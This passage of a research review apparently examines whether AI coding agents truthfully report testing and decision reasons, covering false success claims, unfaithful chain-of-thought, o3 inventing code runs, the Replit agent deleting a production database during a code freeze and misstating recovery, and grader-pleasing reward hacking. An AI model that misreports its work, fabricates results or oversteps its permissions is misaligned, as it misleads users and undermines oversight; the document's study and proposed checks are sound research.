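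Agents usually dismissed their own failing tests. This may often have been reasonable, because code that failed these tests was hardly more likely to be wrong than code that passed them, but a user would still want to know about the failures.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on the probabilities they state by offering them simulated contracts that paid one dollar for a solved task and cost one dollar for a failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their stated estimates, but because those estimates were overconfident, many models accepted too many contracts and lost potential profit.

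Claude Sonnet 3.5 is a partial exception. After a few contracts, it accepted only about half of new offers, although its stated confidence fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. The model may also have learned more from its failures than its stated estimates showed.

### When a better question finds the fault

In Vagabond Research's *The Bug That Shipped*, five models wrote code for ten situations that often cause failures in live systems, then reviewed it in the same session. Over 3,000 trials, the models found the critical fault 13 per cent of the time in an open review, but they always explained it when the experimenter asked what would happen in a particular situation.

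One program exported a database table by loading all of it into memory. A review wrongly praised the code for handling the rows one at a time. When asked about a table with 500 million rows, the model calculated that the data would take up about 500 gigabytes and crash the server, then recommended the right fix.

The question's mention of 500 million rows strongly hinted that memory was the problem. The original request was only for a function to export a table, and the author concedes that a side project with ten users won't hit these problems. The 100 per cent figure shows that the models can work out the consequences of a scenario, but not that they had already recognised the fault in their own code.

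Kaddour and colleagues' instruction to look for bugs is a fairer test because it doesn't mention a specific fault. One of their patches, which failed, added a field to a library catalogue's search. The ordinary reviewer thought this looked sensible and gave the patch an 85 per cent chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs traced the code further, found that a later function would drop the field, and gave the patch 25 per cent.

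Across all the tasks, 72 per cent of failing patches got an estimate of at least 70 per cent without the instruction, and 45 per cent did with it. Some of this drop was indiscriminate, because GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad patches. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad patches, but that difference could be due to chance. A general request to look for bugs therefore brings out some extra knowledge, but far less than the leading questions, which achieved 100 per cent.

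*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges code differently when it has just written it. The models rated patches either in a new conversation, where the user presented the patch, or in the conversation where they had written it. Their discrimination score was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when they rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same turn.

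The models mainly began to overrate faulty patches. Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation made little difference, so the bias came from the conversation itself. Letting a model reason more didn't reliably remove the bias.

This is the best evidence that a model can fail to use knowledge it has, since the same model could recognise the faults in another setting. But it is uncertain how large the effect is in everyday work. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers also started with a new conversation, yet did little better than guessing. The faulty patches in Khullar and colleagues' study may have been easier to spot because the models wrote them in one attempt without running anything.

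### What agents admit when someone asks

In Redwood Research's post about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Ryan Greenblatt writes that when he asked agents that had skipped part of a job "did you complete the full instructions?", they typically told him at once that they hadn't. The agent that had reported setting up new machines also acknowledged, when he asked, that its script had failed.

The wording of the question mattered. The agent that had left its asynchronous conversion unfinished did not mention the missing parts when Greenblatt asked how the program worked, but it said no when he asked whether it had actually carried out the conversion.

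Greenblatt takes this as a sign that the models may have known "at some level" that the work was incomplete, but he is unsure how available that knowledge was when they wrote their reports. A model may also work out the answer only when asked, because the question gives it a reason to review the transcript.

The agents may also have been agreeing with the doubt in his question. Bui's experiments showed that agents often edit correct code after mistaken complaints. Greenblatt himself notes that asking an AI to review something for issues can make it assume that it has some. Once, an AI repeatedly asked him where the issue was when there wasn't one.

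A fair test would ask agents that had finished their work the same question and count how often they wrongly said no. Greenblatt doesn't report such a comparison. Yang and colleagues' collection of errors can't show how often agents admit them, because they included only cases in which the agent admitted the error. Smyth and colleagues asked no follow-up questions, partly to make the agents less likely to notice they were being tested.

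### Mistakes, unused knowledge and deception

An assistant might report that faulty or untested code works because it is ignorant of the problem, because it fails to retrieve what it knows, or because it withholds it. These explanations predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What researchers should see |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | The assistant gives the same wrong answer to a direct question, and acts on it even when a mistake is costly |
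| Unretrieved knowledge | The assistant gives the right answer once a question or a new conversation directs it to the problem, whatever it expects to gain |
| Withheld knowledge | Signs of the problem appear in the assistant's reasoning before it reports, and the report changes with what it expects readers to check or reward |

Much of the overconfidence about faulty code probably comes from not knowing that the code is faulty. The models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment acted on their mistaken estimates, and the models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment could barely tell good patches from bad ones by reading them. But ignorance is a poor explanation when a model falsely claims to have run a test in a short session, because it can read the whole record of that session.

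A model can fail to retrieve knowledge it has, which explains why it can miss a fault in its own conversation but recognise it in a new one. This is also consistent with GPT-6 Astra finding more unsupported claims when it had a list of things to look for.

Measurements of internal activity further suggest that models contain information missing from their reports. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that an agent's internal activity indicated its confidence far more reliably than the text it generated, and Bottman and Oblomkov's classifier could still detect the truth in models that had learned to bluff. However, a classifier can pick up a pattern that the model never uses to write its answers, so these results don't show whether a model withheld the information or failed to retrieve it.

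The clearest evidence of withholding comes from Højmark and colleagues' tests of a late checkpoint of o3, which reasoned about its grader and then broke its promise without telling the user. But the researchers designed the tasks to create a conflict, so the result doesn't show how often agents withhold problems in ordinary work.

On a common philosophical definition, a liar says something they believe to be false and intends the listener to believe it. So if a model wrongly rates a patch as 85 per cent likely to work and confidently reports that it works, the report is a mistake rather than a lie, even if the model should have checked. An agent could also deceive a user without saying anything false, for example by deliberately leaving a failed script out of its report. Smyth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by asking only whether the report contradicts the record.

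Greenblatt says he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct, clear and obviously intentional way, although they sometimes make up excuses for stopping early that they may or may not believe. In the closest case, a harness let an agent stop only after it had written a fixed sentence declaring that it had completed the task and a checklist. The agent sometimes wrote the sentence without having completed both, which Greenblatt calls "clearly a lie".

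The sentence was false, the transcript contradicted it, and writing it let the agent stop. But the model may have written it as the text needed to end the session, not as a claim for someone to believe. Khullar and colleagues also warn that a model can judge its own work too leniently without trying to deceive anyone.

In a stronger experiment, researchers could pause an agent just before it writes its report and ask a copy of it which tests it had run. If the copy answered correctly and the original still claimed that tests it hadn't run had passed, the false claim probably wouldn't be due to ignorance. Researchers could then tell some agents that the reader would check the transcript, and others that nobody would. An agent that withholds what it knows should report more accurately when it expects a check, although the warning might also prompt it to look more carefully.

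## Are the reasons an assistant gives for its decisions the real ones?

A transcript records which commands an assistant ran, but not why it chose them. If a user asks, the assistant nearly always gives a reason. Suppose it has stored a program's data in SQLite, a small database that fits in one file, and the user asks why. It replies that the program has only one user, so a larger database would be wasteful. That may be a good argument for SQLite, but it may have had nothing to do with the choice.

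A post-hoc justification is a reason that is given after a decision but did not cause it. If the argument is good, it can still help a user decide whether to keep SQLite. But to predict what the assistant will do in the next project, or to stop it from skipping tests, the user needs to know the actual cause.

### How an assistant answers "why did you do that?"

A model generates an explanation the same way it generates code, from the conversation so far, which now includes the request, the code and the user's question. A likely continuation is a reason that a sensible programmer might have had for writing such code, so the model can give that reason whether or not the reason affected its choice.

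When the model explains a decision, it processes the earlier text again or reuses stored results from the first time, so traces of the original computation may still be available. But the explanation doesn't necessarily draw on them.

Chance also affects the choice. Suppose a model is 55 per cent likely to choose SQLite and 45 per cent likely to choose a plain text file. Two runs of the same request could end with different choices, each with a sensible explanation. The choices would differ because of random sampling, which neither explanation is likely to mention.

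A reasoning model's written steps, known as its chain of thought, come before the decision and so can influence it. Researchers call the steps faithful if they reflect what produced the decision.

### Cues that models use without mentioning

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how they planted cues in their prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or examples whose correct answers followed a pattern in their position. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

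Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a more detailed explanation isn't necessarily more honest.

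Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The overall rate for hints that appealed to sycophancy was 53.9 per cent.

A keyword search found acknowledgements of the influence in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the influence and suppress the acknowledgement in their answers. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who reads only the answer will usually miss the acknowledgement.

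The exact rates depend on who or what scores the answers. Young cites a comparison in which three automatic methods classified the same 10,276 answers and produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On sycophancy hints, the methods sometimes agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary benchmark questions. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with different reasoning each time. Reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

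### How Claude added 36 and 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

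Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from text written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The school method is valid and gives 95, so nobody could have spotted the mismatch from the conversation. A model could similarly learn to explain code from the code reviews and forum answers in its training data.

The full study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model by current standards. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and that its tools may introduce artefacts. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours, so researchers couldn't have used the method on a coding agent's full transcript.

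### Asking for the reason afterwards

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) planted a cue, let the model answer, then asked why it had given that answer, as users do. The cue was either the user's opinion about who was at fault in a personal dispute or a pointer to one option in an exam question.

The researchers sampled each prompt ten times with the cue and ten times without it. They counted the cue as important if it made the matching answer at least 50 percentage points more common, and as unimportant if the change was at most 15 points. They also trained the models on explanations that an investigating agent had supported with experiments on other prompts. Each cell below shows how often the model named the cue as a reason, first when the cue was important and then when it wasn't.

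| Model and cue | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 1% / 1% | 84% / 82% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam pointer | 9% / 1% | 59% / 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 61% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam pointer | 38% / 3% | 70% / 29% |

Before training, neither model cited the user's opinion as a reason for its decisions more than about 1 per cent of the time. The larger model cited the exam pointer more often, and was usually right when it did. Its failure to mention a pointer was much weaker evidence that the pointer hadn't affected the decision.

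After training, the smaller model blamed the cue almost as often when it was unimportant as when it mattered. It had learned to write admissions without learning when they were true. The larger model did better, but still blamed unimportant cues about 30 per cent of the time. An assistant that readily admits to being influenced may therefore not be describing the influence correctly.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether models have special access to their own workings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

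This doesn't prove that such access is impossible. Karvonen and colleagues note that Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models on a narrower task. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may require more training data to appear across a wider range of behaviour.

### A coding mistake caused by two names

The same study found causes that would be hard to guess from a transcript. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script with the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma described the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, often after working through each step correctly.

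When the researchers' agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", only one response in 30 was wrong. Changing only one of the names also removed most of the errors. A comment explaining what the parameters did barely helped, and 73 per cent of responses were still wrong. The model had apparently followed the names, which suggest a lower and an upper limit, rather than the arithmetic. An explanation that blamed careless multiplication would have sounded reasonable but been wrong.

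The agent also tested whether Gemma was avoiding any mention of bugs to seem helpful. When the prompt asked about bugs, the error rate fell from 87 to 43 per cent. The agent recorded the hypothesis as refuted. That conclusion is too strong after such a large drop, although the request may have just made Gemma more careful.

In another investigation, a model invented a file name for a tool call because it had been instructed to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, the model pointed out that the file was missing. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that agents report more failures when they don't have to answer in a fixed format.

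### A possible cause that became a fact

Assistants also explain why software fails. A programmer can test these explanations without knowing anything about the model, because they are about the program. Of the 42 faulty technical explanations that Yang and colleagues collected, 25 stated a cause as fact without evidence that ruled out other causes. The other 17 gave an incorrect rule about how something works. For example, one agent claimed that a tool doesn't print its completion message during a dry run, a trial that changes nothing. The user then showed output from a dry run that included the message.

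In a session labelled r4210, an agent presented a guess as fact while diagnosing why a desktop app played no sound. The app's audio passed through stages that adjusted the volume, then into a component called a media-stream destination, which fed an audio player. The agent had delegated part of the diagnosis, and the resulting assessment suggested that the destination might not be receiving audio from the earlier stages. In its final report, the agent stated that the function used to create the destination produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data".

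Nothing the agent had observed singled out that function. A replacement version compiled, but that didn't show what had caused the silence. Bypassing the wider chain of audio components later worked, without showing which component was at fault. To test its explanation, the agent could have replaced only the destination or sent a known sound directly into it.

An assistant's real reason for a decision can rest on a mistaken belief about the code. The explanation here may well have been the agent's real reason for writing the replacement, but it was unsupported as an account of the fault, and a user who believed it might have spent time repairing the wrong component.

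### Code that o3 could not have run

In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), the research organisation Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 without giving it a tool for running code. The model often claimed to have run code anyway, and when challenged, it defended the claim with invented details. In one conversation, it said it had run the code on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer.

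Transluce offered several possible causes. One was that the model no longer had access to its private reasoning from earlier turns. When asked how it had obtained a number, the model might therefore have lacked the text in which it worked the number out, and could only construct a plausible explanation.

That would explain why o3 couldn't give an accurate history, but not why it didn't say so. The model could have inferred that it had no laptop. Transluce was looking for such behaviour in a pre-release version of o3, so the examples don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use or whether newer models still do it.

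### The deleted database at Replit

The best-known case of an agent explaining its own mistake comes from Replit, whose agent builds software from a user's instructions. In July 2025, the agent deleted Jason Lemkin's production database, which held his application's live data. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the code. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a reply reproduced by LatestLY and called it "unacceptable".

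Most of what is publicly known about the agent's statements comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The evidence of deliberate lying is weaker than The Register suggested when it wrote, in the headline of *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), that the service "told fibs galore".

California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent had falsely claimed that unit tests passed. He discovered the problem when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. His post doesn't say whether the tests had failed or had never run. If he learned from the agent's explanation that the claim was false, that evidence also depends on an account the agent gave under pressure.

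The agent was wrong about recovery. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback was impossible. He then found that the rollback worked. SaaStr also says it recovered the data despite the agent's false claims. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, so the accounts differ on how he did it.

The Stack points out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback would also reverse database changes. But the quoted passage describes the development environment, where programmers work on unfinished software, and the deleted data was in production. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases only after the incident. The documentation gave Lemkin a good reason to try the rollback, though it didn't clearly cover restoring live data.

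Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or been unaware of the recovery options. To show that the agent lied, someone would need evidence that it had information about the working rollback when it said that rollback was impossible.

Fortune also reported that the agent explained the deletion by saying it had panicked after database queries returned no results. A person might say this after a serious mistake, and the model could have produced it from human accounts of similar accidents. Nobody appears to have tested whether the empty results caused the deletion. Replit could have restored the session to the moment before the deletion, then run it many times with empty and normal results. If the agent deleted data only when the results were empty, the empty results were probably part of the cause, even if "panicked" was just a familiar word for what happened.

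### Does training reward convincing explanations?

Graders can't see the computation behind a decision, so an invented reason can score as well as the real one, just as an invented test result can. The invented reason could score higher if the real one is embarrassing, such as that the assistant copied the first example in the project. Raters' preference for confident answers could make this worse. Training could plausibly encourage assistants to make up reasons after the fact in this way, but this remains conjecture for coding assistants.

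Yanda Chen and colleagues' results, as Young reports them, provide only indirect support. Outcome-based reinforcement learning made reasoning modestly more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Rewarding the result therefore didn't reliably teach models to disclose how they had reached it. But the reward depended on the outcome, so this doesn't show that training rewarded convincing explanations.

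Yang and colleagues cite systems in which a model learned to write text that pleased its grader. In one, an assistant began to describe its answers as helpful or perfect, and its developers added a principle that it should not judge its own performance. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that imitates software tools inserted assurances of success into its predicted tool output. Its scores from AI judges rose, but its predictions didn't become more accurate.

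Graders don't reward every persuasive message. Yang and colleagues also describe a test in which fixed persuasive replies, written without information about the task, won less than 1 per cent of comparisons with a GPT-4 model. An explanation would normally have to fit the code to convince a grader, but post-hoc justifications often fit the code too.

Imitation may be enough to explain many of these justifications. Anthropic attributes the explanation in the addition example to training text in which people describe the school method, without assuming that the model was rewarded for persuasion. Later training could strengthen or weaken the habit.

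### When the stated reason does matter

Written reasoning sometimes reflects the work that produced the answer. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found internal activity that matched its stated step of taking the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When it was given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led to that answer.

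Anthropic also changed an intermediate step to see whether the model depended on it. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude first activated a representation of Texas, then answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, Claude answered Sacramento. This change in the answer is stronger evidence that Claude used the representation than finding the representation alone.

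An incomplete account of an assistant's reasons can still be useful. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend using written reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not treating it as a sufficient explanation without further checks. If an agent writes that it will skip a test because the test is slow, a reviewer can intervene, even if speed wasn't the only reason.

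Researchers can test a stated reason without looking inside the model. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be more consistent with themselves, describes changing the factor that the model called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. In the SQLite example, a researcher could run the original request 30 times, then run it 30 times with 500 simultaneous users instead of one. If the assistant chose SQLite 27 times for one user and 4 times for 500, the number of users clearly mattered. If it still chose SQLite 26 times for 500 users, its explanation would look doubtful.

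The researcher should also change things that the explanation didn't mention. If another file in the project already uses SQLite, and removing it changes the choice just as much, the stated reason is incomplete. A real reason can also fail the test. If the existing file and the single user were each enough to produce the choice, removing either one alone would change nothing.

Researchers can also test an assistant's stated reasoning by altering it. Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut off Claude models' reasoning or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answers changed. The effect varied considerably between tasks. If an agent produces the same design after someone reverses a supposedly essential step, the design probably didn't depend on that step.

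Tools that read a model's internal activity are not yet a dependable way to find the real reasons for its decisions. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three such tools and asked it to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change another model's behaviour. Claude's predictions were no better with the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely stated that one caused the other.

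Few users will run an agent 60 times to learn why it chose a database. Testing the explanation's claims about the software is usually easier. For example, a load test can show whether SQLite can handle the expected number of users, regardless of why the assistant chose it.

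## What makes assistants test their code and report what they tested?

A user who can't find out why an agent made a choice can still change what it does next. Remedies can change the agent's instructions, the harness that runs it, or the model's training. A remedy may make the agent test more without improving its code, or lead to better code without making its report of its testing more accurate. Most studies measure only whether the code is correct.

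### Supplying the build and test commands

An agent can't test a project that it can't build. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured how much it helps to tell the agent how to build the project. They collected 112 security bugs from 84 open-source projects and had Claude Sonnet 4.0 try to fix each bug twice, once with the project's build and test scripts in the prompt and once without.

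They ran each patched program on the input that had originally triggered the bug. They also ran tests that the agent never saw, which the project's maintainers had written for their own fix. Each cell below gives the result without the scripts, then with them.

| Language | Patch blocked the original trigger | Patch passed the maintainers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ (25 bugs) | 72.0% → 92.0% | 28.0% → 36.0% |
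| Go (62 bugs) | 72.6% → 69.4% | 40.3% → 41.9% |
| Rust (25 bugs) | 80.0% → 84.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% |

The scripts helped most with C and C++, plausibly because those projects use many different build systems, while Go and Rust projects mostly share standard commands that an agent can guess. But the 20-point gain amounts to five bugs, and the researchers ran each version only once.

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* describes the gain as a 20-point rise in the success rate, which is true only if success means blocking the original trigger. According to the maintainers' tests, the scripts helped with two more C and C++ bugs.

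A bug in the programming language PHP shows how the two measures can differ. PHP's range function, which makes a list of values between two limits, crashed on range(9.9, []) because it treated a non-text value as text. The maintainers corrected the type check. A more defensive patch would raise an error unless both limits are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one also rejects range(9.9, '0'), which PHP is supposed to accept. An agent that wrote the defensive patch could truthfully report that the crash was gone and all existing tests passed.

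Newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. Claude Opus 4.7 blocked the trigger for 90.2 per cent of the 112 bugs, but about a third of those patches failed the maintainers' tests. In *PatchBench* (2026), which covers 11 agents and 213 tasks, 83.1 per cent of patches stopped the original crash, but the agents fully solved only 45.3 per cent of the tasks. Some of the maintainers' tests may check conventions that the bug report didn't mention, so a patch that fails them isn't necessarily bad.

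Developers often put build and test commands in a context file, usually called AGENTS.md, which the harness gives the agent at the start of a session. A sample file in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) lists the commands for installing, starting and testing a project. It also includes an instruction to prefer single tests to the whole suite because they run faster. An agent that follows this instruction may miss a regression that those tests don't cover, so the file should also specify when to run the full suite.

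*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether context files help agents with Python tasks. Agents followed the instructions and tested more thoroughly, but did not solve significantly more tasks. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4 per cent on average, which could easily be chance, and files generated by a model lowered it slightly. Generated files also increased the cost by 20 to 23 per cent. The paper recommends including only requirements that the project's other documentation doesn't cover. Together with the results for C and C++, this suggests that test commands help most when the agent couldn't have found them by itself.

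Telling an agent which tests matter may work better than teaching it a procedure. When *TDAD* gave a small model long instructions for test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests before the code, the regression rate rose from 6.08 to 9.94 per cent. The researchers suggest that the instructions took up space the model needed for the project and led it to change more files. A short prompt with a map of the tests at risk counteracted both problems. A larger model might handle the long instructions better.

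### Asking for evidence

Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, recommends turning a manual test into a series of commands and pasting them, with their output, into the code review. He also wants every change to come with an automated test that fails if someone removes the change. This requirement excludes tests that would pass without the change, like those in Greenblatt's example, which ran only the old version of the code. Willison bases this advice on his own experience, not on an experiment.

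Asking for the command and its output would have helped in the session where an agent filtered a code checker's results and then reported "All clean." Yang and colleagues point out that the one line left after filtering, placed beside the claim, would have shown only that the check had finished. It is safer to ask for the unfiltered output and, if the claim matters, to find it in the transcript, because a model can write convincing output for a command that never ran, as the early version of o3 did.

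Models can still overclaim when they have genuine output. Gao asked two models to judge 16 software checks, sometimes with the record of the run and sometimes without it. The models gave 122 verdicts, all of them correct, but 16 of the answers misreported a fact and 11 others claimed more than the evidence allowed.

A user can also ask directly what the agent did not check. Greenblatt's agents usually admitted to unfinished work when he asked whether they had completed the full instructions. "Which parts did you not run?" is probably safer than "Are you sure this works?" because it doesn't suggest that the code is wrong, so the agent has less reason to make needless edits. Nobody appears to have measured how accurate agents' answers to such questions are. Guo and colleagues' experiments found that telling agents in advance to report problems reduced concealment, but a good deal of it remained.

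The request may work better at the end of a session than at the beginning. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study by McMillan in which agents followed their instructions less closely as a session went on.

Users can ask for a report that keeps the work separate from the evidence. In the session about the dropdown menu for choosing a domain, the agent reported after a successful build that all changes were in place. If the build was its only check, it could have written this instead:

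| Part of the report | What the agent could have written |
|---|---|
| Changed | The mapping form now has a dropdown menu for the domain. I updated the server code to match. |
| Run | The project's build command, after the last edit. |
| Observed | The build finished without errors. |
| Not tested | I have not opened the page or saved an entry. I have not checked whether other controls on the page also set the domain. |

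The fault was in those other controls. The agent could write the last row without knowing about the fault, because it only needed to compare the request, which covered choosing a domain anywhere on the page, with a build that exercised none of the page's controls.

### Letting the harness decide when the work is complete

A harness can enforce a check that an agent might skip. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes a harness for writing programs that control industrial machines. The harness, not the model, decides whether a task is complete. It records the result of each required check and invalidates all earlier results whenever the agent changes the code. It also compares reported outcomes with the log of tool calls, and marks a claimed success as unchecked if the log doesn't support it. Before delivery, it confirms that the file is identical to the one that last compiled.

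This design prevents the common mistake of testing one version and delivering another. It can't detect when the required checks miss something the user wanted, so a person still has to choose them well.

Other harnesses prompt the agent to check its own work or have another model check it. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 such designs on seven models, using tasks from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. The gains below are in percentage points, averaged over the models, and the costs are multiples of the cost without the remedy.

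| Remedy | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Cost on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction at the start (2 designs) | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 and 0.93–0.94 |
| Reminders during the work (3) | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 and 0.85–0.89 |
| Request to recheck at the end (8) | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | Up to 1.76 and 1.56 for designs that reject the work |
| Review by another model (4) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 and 1.00–1.04 |

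Depending on the model, agents followed only 6.2 to 13.6 per cent of their edits with a recognised check before editing again or finishing. After a reminder phrased as a user's message, they nearly always ran something within two steps, though not always the right check. One agent confirmed that a document compiled but overlooked the forbidden word changes it had made.

Requests to recheck at the end used a lot of resources because the agents resumed work. When the harness rejected the work in a message written as if from the user, agents changed files in 86 to 96 per cent of runs. In one of these runs, an agent found that its search pattern missed some dates and fixed the pattern. Extra testing can also do damage. After a harness prompted it to recheck a website, one agent left test content on the live branches and failed the task.

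Review by another model gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. The reviewer, a fairly cheap model called Qwen3.7-Plus, started in a fresh conversation. It could run its own checks on the work but couldn't change it, and it sent its findings back to the agent. In one task, an agent had translated an old COBOL program into Python, and the agent's own comparisons of the two versions all passed. The reviewer tried an amount that fell below zero and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original format had no room for one. The agent then fixed the error.

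Such a reviewer can catch a mistake that is in both the agent's code and its tests, which rereading often misses. It did better than the results for the reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* and for Advani's graders might suggest, probably because it could run the program. Its advice still lowered some models' scores, and in one run it found a real fault too late for the agent to finish fixing it. A harness could at least include such a fault in the final report. Zhang and colleagues scored only the finished work, so their results don't show whether the agents' reports became more honest.

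Automatically testing and repairing code in a loop can make it worse if the test results are wrong. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports that test-driven loops raised the accuracy of web applications built by a very simple agent from 65.1 per cent to as much as 87.3 per cent. With a full-featured agent using the same model, the best loop raised accuracy by 4.8 points, which was not statistically significant, and two others lowered it. Because of mistaken test results, the agent tried to repair code that worked and used up its attempts before it reached the real faults.

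### When someone else can see the result

An agent may also report more carefully if another party can check the outcome. In Advani's telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could do so, agents falsely claimed success in 3 per cent of failures, compared with 45 per cent in airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail. Agents admitted 79 per cent of their telecom failures.

Telecom agents also failed about half as often, so the difference is even larger across all runs. By Advani's counts, about 10 per cent of airline and retail runs ended in a false success, compared with 0.4 per cent of telecom runs.

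This doesn't prove that the customer's ability to check caused the difference. The telecom tasks produced only 15 false successes. Agents may also notice failures more easily in these tasks, since a customer can report that a phone still has no signal. To isolate the cause, researchers could run the same telecom tasks with a customer who can't see the result.

In software, the second party could be the user opening the application or a service that runs the tests on every proposed change. If Advani's hypothesis holds for code, these checks would improve the agent's report as well as catch faults. They would probably work best during the session, when the agent can still respond to the result.

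### Checking the report itself

A harness could also check the agent's report before the user reads it. Yang and colleagues compared FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra a list of typical faults to look for, with simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims.

The researchers scored both methods by macro-F1. For each class of claim, supported and unsupported, F1 combines precision (the share of the method's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the class that it finds):

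F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, so the unsupported claims as a group count as much as the more numerous supported ones. FaithDetector scored 93.06 per cent and the simple request 80.42 per cent. Yang and colleagues' published rates imply the following counts for the 2,356 claims.

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
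| Unsupported claims flagged, of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Unsupported claims missed | 63 | 195 |
| Supported claims flagged by mistake, of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |

In a test on 409 reports, FaithDetector raised about one false alarm for every ten reports. One concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The annotators had accepted the agent's claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. An agent whose reports had to pass such a detector would run some pointless checks.

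The 93 per cent figure may slightly overstate how well the method works. Yang and colleagues excluded claims that they couldn't settle themselves, and those are likely to be hard for a detector too. The same team also designed both the detector's instructions and the annotation rules. FaithDetector still works well enough to help choose which claims a person should look at, which is how the researchers recommend using it.

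Simpler warning systems produce many more false alarms. Advani's classifier, which looks for word patterns, found 72 per cent of false successes when it flagged a tenth of all runs, but half of those flags were wrong.

### Rewarding honest estimates

Checks in the harness have to run every time, whereas training could change what the model writes without being asked. One approach is to have the model state a probability p that its code works, then penalise the squared gap between p and the result, counting working code as 1 and faulty code as 0. Forecasters call this penalty the Brier score. If the code's true chance of working is c, the average penalty is

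c × (1 − p)² + (1 − c) × p² = (p − c)² + c × (1 − c)

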